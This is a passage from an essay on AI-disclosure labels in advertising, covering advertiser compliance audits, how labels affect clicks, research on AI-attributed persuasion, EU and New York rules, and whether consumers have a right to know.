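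### How many advertisers comply?

Very few advertisers seem to mention AI. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes an audit in which Resemble AI searched Meta's public archive for 509 companies in September 2026. Resemble AI ran 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements through its own detector, which flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files came from advertisements whose text mentioned AI.

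Resemble AI sells detection software and advertises it on the last page of its report. Its detector can also flag genuine files by mistake. If it did so for 2% of them, for example, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be false alarms. Because false alarms inflate the reported rates, those rates may not be a floor, as Resemble AI calls them. Its reason for the term is that it scanned most of the files only for visual signs and ignored the sound, so it could have missed some AI content.

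Even a high rate of false alarms wouldn't change the main finding much, because two disclosures would still be almost none out of 2,700 files. A bigger problem is that the figure doesn't measure how many advertisers broke the law. Resemble AI couldn't establish where most of the advertisements ran, and many may have run where no labeling law applied. Some of the files may date from before August, when the EU's labeling duty began. Fewer than half of the flagged files that the company examined further showed a person, which is what New York's law covers. Counting mentions in the text could also miss a notice inside the picture or a label that Meta added.

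To measure compliance, researchers would need a sample of advertisements that certainly required a label, such as recent ones with synthetic presenters that ran in New York. Advertisers could supply production records, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on a detector. I would be surprised if compliance were high, because a $1,000 fine would do little to deter a company that expects a label to reduce clicks.

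### Do labels put people off?

The most widely cited figure is a 31.5% fall in click rate when an advertisement carried a disclosure that AI had helped make it. The NYU Stern researchers who reported the lead of up to 19% for fully AI-made advertisements also reported this fall. Rijo reports that the IAB cites it to argue against labeling everything.

If both figures apply to the same advertisements, the label more than cancels AI's advantage. For every 100 clicks on a human-made advertisement, an unlabeled AI-made one would get up to 119 and a labeled one about 82. Advertisers would then have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, or to hire a designer if they had to disclose it.

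People may have clicked less for reasons other than thinking the advertisement was deceptive. Some may dislike AI-made pictures or want companies to pay photographers, and others may have found the notice distracting. Researchers could separate distraction from objections to AI by showing some people a notice of the same size with neutral wording, such as "Made in our Ohio studio". If that notice reduced clicks almost as much, most of the fall would be due to the presence of a notice rather than the mention of AI.

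A label that reduces clicks doesn't necessarily harm customers. Someone who prefers human-made advertising and scrolls past a labeled advertisement has used the information as intended. The advertiser loses a customer whatever the reason, but customers lose something only if they wrongly take the label as a sign of a bad product.

### Does the effect depend on the appeal?

Knowing that AI wrote a message probably puts people off more when the message is emotional than when it is factual. In *The AI-authorship effect*, Kirk and Givi (2025) found that people were less inclined to recommend a company or stay loyal to it when they believed AI had written its emotional message. The effect was weaker for factual messages.

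One likely reason is that some emotional messages include a claim about the sender. Suppose a phone maker writes to a customer, "We were heartbroken to hear about the fire." If a model wrote the line and nobody at the company knew about the fire, the sentence is false, and the customer can see this on learning who wrote it. But the truth of "Your battery is under warranty for two years" doesn't depend on who wrote it.

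Many emotional advertisements evoke a feeling in the reader without claiming that the writer shares it. The line about a grandmother's laugh does this, as does most aspirational copy. If AI labels put people off because the message seems insincere, a label should weaken these advertisements less than it would a letter of sympathy. An experiment could test this by attributing each kind of message to a person or to AI, with a factual message for comparison.

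The pattern is different for political arguments. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message that argued against their position, such as a case against vaccination for someone who favored it. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but the researchers told some that humans had written it and others that AI had.

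When people thought an opposing argument came from AI, they were more receptive to it in the first two experiments, more willing to share it and look for more information in the third, and less hostile towards the other side in the fourth. Tormala explains that people see AI as unbiased, well informed and not trying to persuade them.

People can be open to an argument without accepting it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with a political chatbot, a notice that the content was AI-generated barely changed how far opinions moved. People may also have been comparing AI with a human opponent they already distrusted. If so, a label would help an argument less when it came from a neutral source or an ally.

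The belief that AI has no intention to persuade is dangerous in advertising, because a company that uses AI to write a sales pitch has given it that purpose. Someone who sees "AI-generated" on a comparison of two phones might take it for a neutral summary. Tormala notes that the research did not depend on whether the arguments were accurate, so people's openness to AI-written arguments could also help misinformation spread.

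The click study and the Stanford experiments are compatible because the first measured interest in advertisements and the second measured willingness to listen to an opponent. Together they suggest that a label's effect depends on what people expect from AI in that setting, which has little to do with the message itself. In advertising, people seem to expect a cheap substitute for a photographer, and in a disagreement, a well-read neutral party.

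### What a label leaves out

A label would be evidence of deception only if AI-made advertisements misled people more often than human-made ones. Suppose a person sees 1,000 advertisements, 300 of them made by AI, and 10% of both the AI-made and human-made ones are misleading. Someone who ignores every labeled advertisement avoids 30 misleading ones, but also misses 270 honest ones and still sees 70 misleading ones that have no label.

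The label would remain a poor guide even if AI-made advertisements were misleading twice as often, because 60 of the 300 labeled ones would be misleading and 240 honest. These figures also assume that every advertiser obeys the rules, but dishonest advertisers are the least likely to do so.

Readers learn even less about manipulation from a label. The phone advertisement about the daughter who calls for help would play on the same fear and guilt with "AI-generated" printed underneath. Knowing that a model wrote it doesn't help a reader judge how likely a dead battery is to matter. Showing people the political chatbot's instructions did weaken its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

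The EU's rule on public-interest text is a partial exception. Companies can leave off the label if a person has properly reviewed the text, and the European Commission says such a review must at least include checking the facts. A label on an AI-written health claim could therefore mean that nobody checked it. But a cautious company might also label text it had checked, and few readers will know about the exemption.

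Under the Commission's guidelines, labelling a deep fake does not make misleading advertising lawful, and a label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise exaggerate its phone's battery life and escape punishment by admitting that it had used AI.

### Is there a right to know?

Supporters of labels can accept all of this and still argue that people have a right to know. The New York bill's stated justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, is that unmarked synthetic media "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction". That argument is strongest when a picture serves as evidence. For example, a photograph of a restaurant's pasta shows customers much more about what they will get than an AI-generated image does.

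WHYY describes customers in Philadelphia who objected to restaurants' AI-generated pictures on these grounds. Others complained that the restaurants should have hired a local photographer. That complaint has nothing to do with deception, but how a restaurant makes its advertising is still a legitimate reason to choose or avoid it, much as some people want to know where a shirt was made.

A general duty to label also has drawbacks. A label that deters a third of potential customers penalizes a small business that uses AI honestly because it can't afford a photographer. Labels can also be wrong. Rijo recounts that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools, and that Meta renamed it "AI info" after photographers complained. The new name avoids the false claim but gives viewers almost no information. And if nearly every advertisement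 eventually involves some AI, labelling them all won't help people tell them apart.

The case for labeling ordinary written copy is much weaker than the case for labeling realistic pictures. Readers have never had reason to assume that a slogan reflects its writer's opinion, since companies pay copywriters to praise products they may not use. Knowing that a model wrote "Plays 20 hours of video on one charge" doesn't help readers decide whether to believe it. Existing laws are therefore probably right not to require labels on most written advertising.

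Written testimonials are different because they rely on a real person's experience to persuade. If a model invents a customer who says that the phone saved her life, readers need to know that she doesn't exist, but the advertiser should withhold the testimonial rather than label it. The FTC's rule on fake reviews already bans such testimonials.

The most useful thing for a sales chatbot to disclose is its goal. The EU's rules require a shop's chatbot to make clear that it is AI, and the IAB would add the words "AI-powered". The shoppers in the bookshop experiment already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, but most didn't notice that someone had told it which books to sell.
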